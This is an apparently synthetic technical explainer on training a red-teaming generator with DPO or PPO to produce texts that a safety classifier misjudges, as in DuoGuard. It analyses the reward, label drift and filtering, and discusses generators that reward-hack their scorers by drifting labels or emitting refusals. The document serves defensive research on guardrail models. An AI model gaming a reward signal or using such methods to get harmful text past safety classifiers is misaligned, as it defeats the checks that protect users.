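# Training a red-teaming generator with direct preference optimisation instead of PPO, using a classifier as the reward

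## Red-teaming generators, safety classifiers and the two ways of training

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out where it fails. With language models, it usually means writing inputs that draw out harmful text or get harmful text past the safeguards around the model. A red-teaming generator is a language model that automates part of this work. Developers train it to write inputs on which a safety system fails.

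Training a red-teaming generator requires a score for each input it writes and an algorithm that uses the scores to update the generator. A safety classifier can supply the scores. Developers have mostly used reinforcement learning as the algorithm, in particular proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, learns from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. DuoGuard, a 2025 project to build a small multilingual safety classifier, used DPO to train its generator.

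### What safety classifiers do and how they fail

A safety classifier, or guardrail model, estimates the probability that a text is harmful. It usually sits between a chatbot and its users, where it checks the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold. These classifiers tend to be much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to run quickly on every message (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DuoGuard*). Most are built from pretrained language models. Some write out a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a few add an explanation, which takes time. DuoGuard replaces the last layer of a language model so that the model returns a classification directly.

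A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it passes as safe, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 18 guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.58% of the harmful ones and flagging 9.11% of the harmless ones. Many of the other models had one rate far higher than the other. For Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 it was the false positive rate, and for LlamaGuard-4 and WildGuard it was the false negative rate.

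A classifier with a 9% error rate can raise many more false alarms than correct ones if harmful messages are rare. Suppose that one message in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, a classifier with PolyGuard's error rates would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 900 harmless ones, or ten false alarms for each correct alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but adds false alarms, and raising it has the reverse effect. To reduce both errors at once, developers have to improve the classifier, and for that they need examples it gets wrong.

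Classifiers pick up on words that are common in harmful text and then flag harmless requests that contain them. The XSTest benchmark tests for this weakness, and the guardrail presented in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reduced its false positive rate there to 4%. Classifiers can also miss harmful text when it is disguised. For TRACE benchmark prompts that hid their content behind simple encodings, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on chatbot replies fell to about 30%, compared with 84% overall. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.) Open safety data is mostly in English, and classifiers tend to do worse in other languages, a weakness that motivated DuoGuard.

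Finding such errors by hand is slow. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, a large collection for its time. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, sampled half a million test questions from a language model that they had not trained for the task. Only 3.7% of the questions got an offensive reply from the chatbot under test, but that was still more than 18,000 failures. Training the generator raises this rate by making it produce more of the inputs that cause failures. Developers can also add these inputs to the training data of the system that failed. DuoGuard uses its generator solely for this purpose, to produce training examples for the classifier, especially in languages where real examples are scarce.

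### The classifier as target and the classifier as judge

Research on automated red teaming uses safety classifiers in two roles, which are easy to confuse because in both, a generator gets its reward from a classifier.

In DuoGuard, the classifier is the target. It scores the generator's text directly, with no chatbot involved, and the reward is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The generator can therefore earn reward with either a harmful text that the classifier passes or a harmless one that it flags.

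Perez and colleagues targeted a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a separate classifier as the judge. Their generator wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and the classifier estimated how likely it was that the reply was offensive. Most later work follows this pattern. For example, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker, a model under attack and a judge as three separate parts. In this setting, a successful input need not look harmful. At most 19% of the questions from the generators of Perez and colleagues were themselves offensive, so a classifier that checked only the questions could correctly have passed most of them.

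When the classifier acts as the judge, its mistakes therefore corrupt the reward. For example, *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that a hate-speech classifier gave high rewards to prompts that did not draw toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the generator learns to exploit the scoring without eliciting harmful replies from the target model. When the classifier is the target, however, developers want to find this kind of mistake.

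The correct label then has to come from somewhere other than the classifier. DuoGuard uses the known label of the seed, the text that the generator rewrites into new candidates. It instructs the generator to keep harmful texts harmful and safe texts safe. If a rewrite still turns a harmful text safe or a safe text harmful, which can be called label drift, the seed's label no longer applies, and the generator may receive a high reward for a text that the classifier judged correctly.

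Commercial products often combine a classifier with a chatbot that has its own safety training, so an attack success rate for the whole system is a poor measure of the classifier. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the refusals that came from the guardrail from those that came from the model behind it. The guardrail's share was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99% in three settings that would look the same in an ordinary table of results. Some training schemes also combine the two. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), an attacker and a guard train against each other while a frozen model sits behind the guard. The discussion below mainly covers the simpler case, in which the classifier is the only target. Experiments that use a classifier as the judge are still relevant to the choice between DPO and PPO, since both algorithms can work with either kind of reward, but the success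 rates from those experiments don't apply when the classifier is the target.

### How PPO and DPO train a generator

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the actions are the tokens (words or word fragments) it writes one after another, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training the generator means shifting these probabilities towards texts that earn a high reward.

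PPO does this in a loop. The current generator writes a batch of candidates and the classifier scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards it and the updated generator writes a new one.

The updates have to stay small because the batch is only informative about the generator that wrote it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited them by clipping, which means that once the probability of a choice has moved by more than a set proportion, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it in the same direction. They tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result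 got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a limit of 20%, but −0.39 without any limit, largely because training went badly wrong on one task.

Language models usually get a second restraint, a penalty based on a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the generator from before training. The reward shrinks as the generator's probabilities move away from the copy's. A coefficient, β (beta), sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a generator can settle on a single text that scores well and repeat it.

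DPO keeps the reference model and β but drops PPO's value function and its loop, so the model writes nothing during training. In the original method (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), a model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer, and all the pairs are collected before training starts. The training resembles training a classifier. For each pair, the algorithm works out how far the policy has raised or lowered each text's probability relative to the reference model, and it adjusts the policy to favour the preferred text on this measure. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have more influence on the update. To train a red-teaming generator this way, developers replace the human raters with the classifier and prefer the candidate that it gets wrong.

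Converting classifier scores into preference pairs preserves which of two candidates was better but not by how much. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists DPO's equal treatment of all pairs among its weaknesses. With human raters there was often no finer information to lose, but a classifier gives every candidate a score, which PPO can use directly.

Two pairs of terms describe where the training texts come from:

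- Training is on-policy when the texts come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from an older version or from another model.
- Training is online when the model keeps writing new texts during training and something scores them, and offline when the whole set is ready before training starts.

PPO is online and nearly on-policy, since it makes only a few passes over each batch. DPO in its original form is offline. Even if the model being trained wrote all the pairs itself, they are on-policy only at the first step and become more off-policy with each update. Lambert names this as researchers' main explanation for why DPO may have a lower ceiling than online methods. An intermediate option is to run DPO on one set of pairs, have the updated model write another set, and repeat.

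### From toxicity rewards to DuoGuard

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, gave the first large demonstration of a generator trained on a classifier's score. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older relative of PPO that also relies on a value function. Their reward was the negative logarithm of the probability that the reply was inoffensive, close in form to the reward DuoGuard later used. With the weakest penalty for departing from the starting model, the generator drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained generator. But its questions were less varied, with 78% containing the same word.

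Others built on this design. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) added a step for training the toxicity classifier. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added rewards for novelty and used PPO for all three reinforcement learning methods it compared. By the end of 2024, when Beutel and colleagues published OpenAI's method, online reinforcement learning was the usual way to train an attacker on a classifier's score. Some attackers from 2026 use another online algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

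DPO came from a different line of work, which aimed to make chatbots behave as people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues presented it as stable and computationally light, and tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers of well-known open models soon adopted it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees that it is simpler but adds that several later comparisons found that online reinforcement learning gave slightly better results.

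DuoGuard brought the two lines together in February 2025. A later version appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026 under the title *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. The system has two models, which train in alternation:

| Part | What Deng and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Generator | Dolphin 2.9.4, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters |
| Classifier | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and a new final layer |
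| Seeds | About 2.06 million labelled texts: 81.4% English, 8.9% French, 5.2% Spanish, 4.5% German |

The generator is sixteen times the size of the classifier it targets. It has to be uncensored because a model with ordinary safety training would often refuse to write harmful text, and Deng and colleagues still had to filter out refusals. The seeds come from existing open datasets. To keep the classifier from relying on keywords, they included harmless medical, legal and political questions that contain sensitive words, and removed some of the harmful examples dominated by a few specific terms. In each round, the generator writes eight candidates per seed. The candidates that the classifier gets wrong are used as new training data for the classifier and as the preferred responses in the generator's preference pairs.

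Deng and colleagues acknowledge that many reinforcement learning algorithms could maximise their reward. They say they chose DPO over PPO for "training stability and computational efficiency", but they give no further justification and report no PPO run that would let readers check either claim.

The reasons closely match the general case made for DPO in 2023, but DuoGuard only partly shares the conditions behind that case. With human preferences, PPO requires developers to train a reward model first, and DPO removes that step. DuoGuard does not gain this advantage, because its classifier already supplies the reward and is needed in any case. The other large advantage was that the model does not have to generate text during training. Deng and colleagues call DPO an offline algorithm, but their generator writes new candidates in every round, so this advantage holds only within a round. The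 original advantages that apply in full are the simpler update and not needing a value function.

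## The reward: how wrong the classifier is

DuoGuard scores each candidate by the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Write x̃ for the candidate, y for the label of its seed, and p(y | x̃) for the probability that the classifier assigns to that label when it reads the candidate. The reward is

r = −log p(y | x̃),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the negative log-likelihood of the correct label. If the classifier is certain of the correct label, the reward is 0, and it rises as the probability falls:

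| Probability of the correct label | Reward | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Right, almost certain |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Undecided |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | Wrong, almost certain |

Each tenfold fall in the probability adds 2.30 to the reward, so lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1.

The same formula covers both kinds of error. The classifier might give a candidate a 10% probability of being harmful when the seed is harmful, or a 90% probability when the seed is safe. In both cases the correct label has a probability of 0.1, so the reward is 2.30.

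Training needs both harmful and harmless seeds. If all the seeds were harmful, every new training example would be labelled "harmful", and the classifier could fit them all by flagging more of everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) included harmless seeds for a similar reason in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They trained a chatbot against an attacker, and without harmless requests the chatbot could have won by refusing everything. *DARWIN* (2026) also trains a guardrail model on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts.

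### Properties of the reward

The reward is the classifier's training loss. The classifier is trained to lower the average of −log p(y | x̃) over its training texts, and the generator is trained to raise it, so Deng and colleagues can analyse the system as a minimax game. If the labels are right, the classifier has the most to learn from the candidates with the highest reward. The match between reward and loss is exact only in the theory, because the classifier they built gives a separate probability for each of 12 categories of harm, and its loss is the sum of 12 terms.

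The reward has no upper limit. When the classifier gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, the reward is 13.8, about fifteen times the reward at a probability of 0.4, although the classifier is wrong in both cases. An algorithm that uses the size of the reward, such as PPO, can learn mostly from a few extreme candidates. Deng and colleagues rule out unbounded rewards in their convergence proof by assuming that the probability never falls below some positive number γ, which caps the reward at −log γ. Their practical algorithm needs a cap less because it builds preference pairs using only whether the classifier was wrong.

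Computing the reward also requires the classifier's probabilities, which developers can easily get if they train their own classifier. If they use an open guardrail model that writes its verdict as a word, they can take the scores it gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word and rescale them to add up to 1. Commercial moderation services are harder to use. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left them out of its tests because outsiders cannot simply read the services' scores as probabilities.

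Even when the probabilities are available, they may be poor measures of doubt. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is correct on 90% of the texts on which it is 90% confident. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guardrail models on 12 benchmarks and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On prompts, the best model, WildGuard, had a gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the worst, the original Llama Guard, had a gap of 28.5. They consider any gap above 10 points poor. The models were mostly too confident. On one test set, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. On prompts written to attack chatbots, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its gap grew to 34.9 points.

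An overconfident classifier gives the generator almost no signal on the texts it classifies correctly. Any correct prediction made with more than 90% confidence gives a reward below 0.11, which falls to 0.010 at 99% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. A generator that has yet to fool the classifier therefore learns little about which rewrites come closer to doing so. Wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence give a reward of at least 2.30. The reward then works much like a pass/fail score, except that it varies widely among the classifier's errors, and much of that variation may reflect overconfidence more than the seriousness of the error. DPO could still use the small differences among correct predictions, since it needs only an order, but when the differences are this small, the order may be mostly noise.

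### Label drift

The formula uses the seed's label as the candidate's true label, so a rewrite whose meaning has changed enough that the label no longer fits can earn a high reward even though the classifier is right.

Suppose a harmful seed asks how to read a partner's private messages without permission. One candidate asks for the same thing in gentler words, and the classifier wrongly gives it only a 30% probability of being harmful. This real error earns a reward of 1.20. Another candidate asks how to stop other people from reading one's own messages. The classifier correctly gives it a 2% probability of being harmful, but the candidate keeps the seed's "harmful" label, so it earns 3.91, more than three times as much as the real error. This is likely to be common, because the classifier can easily be confident about a text whose true class has plainly changed.

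Label drift harms both models. The generator learns to change the meaning of its seeds, which is easier than finding the classifier's weak points. The classifier then trains on the mislabelled texts and, in this example, would learn to flag ordinary questions about privacy.

Even a low rate of drift can spoil much of the new training data, because DuoGuard keeps only the candidates that the classifier appears to get wrong. Suppose that 5% of rewrites drift and that the classifier judges 90% of all texts correctly. Out of 1,000 candidates, 950 keep their label, and the classifier is wrong about 95 of them. The other 50 drift, and the classifier judges 45 of them correctly, but these count as errors because its answers differ from the seed's label. Mislabelled texts therefore make up 45 of the 140 apparent errors, or 32%. Without a check on the labels, this share grows as the classifier improves,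 reaching 63% at 97% accuracy if the rate of drift stays the same.

Researchers at Apple saw drift in practice. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) also rewarded a generator with the loss of a small classifier. Their generator was an earlier model from the uncensored Dolphin series that DuoGuard uses, but they trained it with GRPO. They asked it for either a safe or an unsafe text and labelled the result according to the request. The generator soon began to write unsafe texts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. One text labelled safe asked for a way to manipulate people.

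Ilin and colleagues found that training the generator on the reward did not improve the classifier on ToxicChat, the only benchmark for which they report the effect. Before the reward training, data from a generator fine-tuned only on difficult examples raised the classifier's F1 score on three of four benchmarks but lowered it on ToxicChat from 0.686 to 0.572. The ToxicChat score was then 0.566 after one round of reward training and 0.470 after two. They attribute the lack of improvement to drift, which they found by reading the generated texts, but they do not report how many texts had drifted. Drift caused by the reward cannot explain the fall from 0.686 to 0.572, which came before the reward training. The same drift is still likely with DPO, because it comes from the reward and the labels, not from how the algorithm updates the generator.

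### DuoGuard's filters

Deng and colleagues use four measures to keep the labels correct.

The generator gets one instruction for harmful seeds and another for safe ones. Each names the kind of text to write and asks the generator to keep the seed's subject area, tone and approximate length. *DACE* (2026) also uses separate instructions. DuoGuard's instructions carry some risk, though. They ask for a new text inspired by the seed, which leaves more room for drift than a paraphrase would. They also ask for the new text to be subtle and open to interpretation, which favours texts whose correct label is debatable.

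The base generator, before any fine-tuning, rates how harmful each candidate is, from 1 (absolutely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Candidates from safe seeds stay in the data only if they are rated 2 or less, and candidates from harmful seeds only if they are rated 3 or more. Because borderline texts rated 3 count as harmful, the remaining labelling errors may lean towards harmless texts marked as harmful, which would teach the classifier to raise false alarms. The generator also has to give its rating before its reasons, so the reasoning cannot improve the rating.

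Deng and colleagues discard candidates that are more than 200 characters longer or shorter than the seed. This removes rambling or truncated texts, but it does little to prevent drift, because changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

**Removal of refusals.** They also discard candidates that contain phrases typical of a refusal, in any language. A refusal is an extreme case of drift. It is harmless but carries a harmful seed's label, and a competent classifier will confidently pass it as safe. Without this filter, a generator could earn high rewards by producing refusals.

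The rating does the most to prevent drift, because it is the only one of these measures that checks the meaning of the finished text. It also affects the generator's training, since a candidate that fools the classifier but has the wrong rating can never be preferred in a pair.

The main weakness is that the judge is the generator's base model, so the two are likely to share blind spots. If the base model wrongly regards questions about protecting one's messages as harmful because they mention spying, the generator may write such a question in response to a harmful seed, and the judge will label it harmful too. Training can make this worse because it prefers candidates that the judge labels the same as the seed and the classifier does not, so the generator learns to write text on which the judge and classifier disagree. DuoGuard always treats the judge's label as correct. That is reasonable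 at first, since the judge is much larger, but the classifier improves from round to round while the judge stays the same, so more and more of the disagreements may be the judge's mistakes.

Deng and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy or a run without the filters. Their classifier improved on outside benchmarks after training on the filtered data, so drift cannot have ruined most of that data. But the new data contained far more French, German and Spanish than the seeds did, which could explain much of the improvement even if many labels were wrong.

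Other projects handle drift differently. *CHASE* (2026) uses an independent model to score how well a rewrite keeps the seed's intent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues include a similar check in the reward. The attacker gains a fixed amount if a separate classifier gives the rewrite the same label as the seed, and loses the same amount otherwise. This may not be enough, because when they trained only the attacker, against a chatbot that did not change, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's label fell markedly.

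A fixed penalty would be even weaker with the negative log-likelihood reward, because that reward has no upper limit. In the private messages example, deducting 1 point from the drifted candidate would leave it with 2.91, still well above the 1.20 for the real error. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) avoids this problem by multiplying its score for the attacker's prompt by a rating of how faithful the prompt is to the original objective, so a prompt that abandons the objective scores almost nothing, however good it is otherwise.

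Developers can also treat a very high loss as a warning sign. When Ilin and colleagues selected difficult examples for fine-tuning their generator, they removed the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, then kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. The discarded texts are the ones that would receive the highest negative log-likelihood reward. The 20% cutoff was a rule of thumb, and a cut like this also removes the classifier's worst real mistakes. To clean synthetic data, they had several language models vote on each label and dropped a text if the majority confidently disagreed with its label. A vote among different models would address DuoGuard's weakness more directly, but it would require running several judges on every candidate.

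### Other ways to score a candidate

The simplest alternative is a pass/fail verdict, with a reward of 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. This works with any classifier, including a commercial one that returns nothing else, and no single candidate can dominate. But a correct verdict gets the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%, and if the classifier judges all of a seed's candidates correctly, the generator learns nothing from that seed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues build most of their reward from WildGuard's yes/no verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. DuoGuard also forms its pairs from verdicts. Verdicts and probabilities both score each candidate separately, but some judges compare two candidates directly.

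When the target is a chatbot, developers can compute a reward without a classifier, a judge or a trained reward model. *Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a specific harmful answer. The attacker writes a question and the opening words of a reply, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the target would continue with that answer. The reward rises towards 0 as the answer becomes more likely. Computing it requires the target's probabilities for each word, so Du and colleagues trained the attacker on open models and then tried the resulting attacks on closed ones.

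Fixing the answer gives some protection against drift, because a question on another subject makes that answer less likely. But a harmful reply in different words may score low, and an attacker could raise its score by putting much of the answer into the opening words. Du and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies to check whether the score tracks real harm. They compared the attacker before and after training on four open models and two datasets. Training raised the share of first attempts that succeeded in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, with Mistral-7b, the share fell from 42% to 29%. The score is therefore a useful but imperfect stand-in for harmful replies.

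Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, combine harmfulness with likelihood. They wanted attacks that could plausibly occur in ordinary text, and their reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- the probability, according to Llama Guard 3, that the tested model's output is unsafe
- the same probability for the attack and the output taken together
- the average log-probability per token that the tested model gives to the attack text.

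The first two terms lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. The third has no lower limit in theory, but Hardy and colleagues expect it to stay in a moderate range as long as the attacker writes fluent text. Lowering the weight on this term produced more unsafe output but less natural attacks. At a weight of 0.25, 39% of the tested model's outputs were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best other method they tried, and the attacks were only slightly less likely than text from an untrained model. They trained the attacker with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which is closely related to DPO, so a mixed reward of this kind can also supply preference pairs.

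DuoGuard has no likelihood term and relies on the penalty for straying from the reference model to keep its candidates readable. Adding one could help against nonsense strings that the classifier happens to misclassify, but it would not prevent label drift, because a harmless question can be just as natural as a harmful one. Hardy and colleagues also acknowledge that their results cover only harm that Llama Guard detects, and that it classifies text without the social and cultural context that can make the same words harmful or harmless.

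## How DPO and PPO pursue the same objective

PPO and DPO both aim for a generator that writes candidates with a high reward while staying close to the reference model. PPO repeatedly samples candidates and adjusts the generator. DPO uses a formula for the generator that best meets this goal, which turns the task into predicting which candidate in a pair is preferred. In theory the two algorithms can produce the same generator, but the theory makes assumptions that DuoGuard's preference pairs violate.

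### The shared objective

Consider a single seed. Write p(x̃) for the probability that the generator writes candidate x̃ from this seed, p_ref(x̃) for the reference model's probability of writing it, and c(x̃) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The reward is then r(x̃) = −log c(x̃), and both algorithms try to maximise

J(p) = E[r(x̃)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

E[r(x̃)] is the average reward of the generator's candidates. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x̃) / p_ref(x̃)) over the same candidates. It is 0 if the generator matches the reference model and grows as the generator favours texts that the reference model would rarely write. Training averages this objective over all the seeds.

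Suppose a seed has only three possible candidates, the reference model writes each of them a third of the time, and their values of c are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their rewards are then 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. An untrained generator has an average reward of 1.03 and a divergence of 0. A generator that always writes the third candidate has a reward of 2.30 but a divergence of log 3, or 1.10. With β = 1, the first generator scores 1.03 on the objective and the second scores 1.20. The best possible score is 1.47, achieved by a generator that writes each of the three candidates some of the time.

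According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward texts and keeps it generating the kind of text for which the reward is accurate. The second benefit matters less for a red-teaming generator, since developers want it to find texts that the classifier misclassifies. Preventing collapse matters more, because a classifier learns little from many copies of one mistake.

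### A PPO step

In the usual version of PPO for language models, developers subtract the penalty from each candidate's reward:

R(x̃) = −log c(x̃) − β log(p(x̃) / p_ref(x̃)).

The average of R over the generator's candidates equals J. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so developers can apply the penalty token by token. The classifier's part of the reward is added only at the last token, because the classifier scores complete texts.

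Once the current generator, p_old, has written a batch and the classifier has scored it, the value network estimates, for each token, how much reward was still to come at that point. Write s_t for the seed and the part of the candidate that precedes token t, V(s_t) for the estimate, and R_t for the reward that actually followed. In the simplest case, the advantage of the token is

Â_t = R_t − V(s_t).

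If the value network predicts a reward of 0.7 halfway through a candidate, and the actual reward is 2.3 because the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the advantage is 1.6, ignoring the penalty. PPO should therefore make this continuation more likely. Many implementations refine this with generalised advantage estimation, which also compares the value network's estimates at successive tokens. This makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the accuracy of those estimates.

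To update the generator, PPO compares its new probability for each token a_t with the old one, ρ_t = p(a_t | s_t) / p_old(a_t | s_t), and maximises

E[min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)].

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, if a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 8% has no further benefit. The minimum makes this limit one-sided. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the unclipped term applies, so training can correct the whole error. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little computation. A trust region explicitly limits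 how far one update may move the policy.

The value network trains at the same time, by reducing the squared error of its estimates.

Clipping limits how far the generator moves from the version that wrote the current batch, but the generator could still move any distance over many batches. The β penalty, which is part of the objective itself, limits the generator's total distance from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues also tried a divergence penalty in place of clipping to keep each update small. On their robotics tasks, the best version of that penalty scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

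### The best possible generator

PPO never needs to know what the best generator looks like, but there is a formula for it. Written out as a sum over all possible candidates, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(x̃) [r(x̃) − β log(p(x̃) / p_ref(x̃))].

Taking −β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(p) = −β Σ p(x̃) log[p(x̃) / (p_ref(x̃) exp(r(x̃)/β))].

The denominator, p_ref(x̃) exp(r(x̃)/β), would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ p_ref(x̃) exp(r(x̃)/β), produces one, which can be called p*. The objective then becomes

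J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

Z does not depend on the generator being trained, so training can affect only the second term. A divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, so the best generator is p*.

With the classifier reward, exp(r/β) = exp(−(log c)/β) = c^(−1/β), so

p*(x̃) = p_ref(x̃) · c(x̃)^(−1/β) / Z.

For the three candidates above, p_ref is the same and only c^(−1/β) matters. At β = 1 the weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11, 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10, which add up to 13.11. Dividing each by this total gives the first column of probabilities:

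| c | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 8% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 15% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 76% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the best generator still writes all three candidates. At β = 0.1, it would write the second about once in ten million attempts. Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01 for DuoGuard, and at that value the best generator would in effect write only the third.

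A β this small also magnifies tiny differences in the classifier's scores. If c is 0.495 for one candidate and 0.5 for another, and the reference model is equally likely to produce them, the best generator at β = 0.01 produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second. A score difference that small may well be noise.

Real candidates are not equally likely under the reference model, but at β = 0.01 the best generator would accept much less likely text in return for a modest gain in reward. One extra point of reward makes up for a reference probability that is lower by a factor of e^100, or about 10⁴³. For a text of 50 tokens, that is roughly the same as making every token seven times less likely.

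### From the best generator to DPO's loss

Nobody can compute p* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two candidates from the same seed. Taking logarithms in the formula for p* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best generator:

r(x̃) = β log(p*(x̃) / p_ref(x̃)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every candidate from a seed, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

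The next ingredient is a model of how rewards lead to preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability that candidate w is preferred to candidate l as σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the difference grows. With the classifier reward, the difference is −log c_w + log c_l = log(c_l/c_w). Putting this into the logistic function gives

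P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + c_w/c_l) = c_l / (c_l + c_w).

So the candidate with c = 0.1 should win 83% (0.5/0.6) of comparisons against the one with c = 0.5, and 90% against the one with c = 0.9. The candidate with c = 0.5 should beat the one with c = 0.9 in 64% of comparisons.

DPO expresses the same probability through the generator. Define the margin of a pair as

h = log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − log(p(l) / p_ref(l)).

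The margin measures how far training has shifted the generator towards w and away from l, relative to the reference model. If p is the best generator, then βh equals the difference in reward, and σ(βh) is the Bradley–Terry probability. DPO therefore treats σ(βh) as a prediction of which candidate is preferred and trains the generator to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss is

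L = −E[log σ(βh)],

averaged over the preference pairs. Before training, the generator equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

The gradient shows what each update does:

∇L = −β · E[σ(−βh) · (∇log p(w) − ∇log p(l))].

Training moves against this gradient, which raises the probability of w and lowers that of l. The factor σ(−βh) weights each pair. It is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.12 when βh reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 if βh is −2, which means the generator has moved the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. However, the loss depends only on the ratio between the two candidates, so both can become less likely while the margin grows, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*.

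The cancelled term, β log Z, also explains why DPO needs no value network. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it acts as a value function for the reference model, a baseline for the reward a seed offers. Omitting this baseline from a policy gradient does not change the best generator, but it can make the updates very noisy. PPO's value network has to learn such a baseline, whereas DPO removes it by subtraction.

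For the same reason, only reward differences between candidates from the same seed matter. If the classifier gave half as much probability to the correct label on all of a seed's candidates, every reward would rise by 0.69, but c_l / (c_l + c_w) and p* would not change. If the classifier is uniformly weak on a seed, neither algorithm shifts the generator towards any of that seed's candidates, although they may be valuable training data for the classifier.

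### What β does during DPO training

The preference probabilities do not depend on β. In the example, the candidate with c = 0.1 should beat the one with c = 0.5 in 83% of comparisons. β determines how far the generator has to move to match that probability, because the margin must reach log(c_l/c_w) / β. For this pair, the required margin is 1.6 at β = 1 and 161 at β = 0.01.

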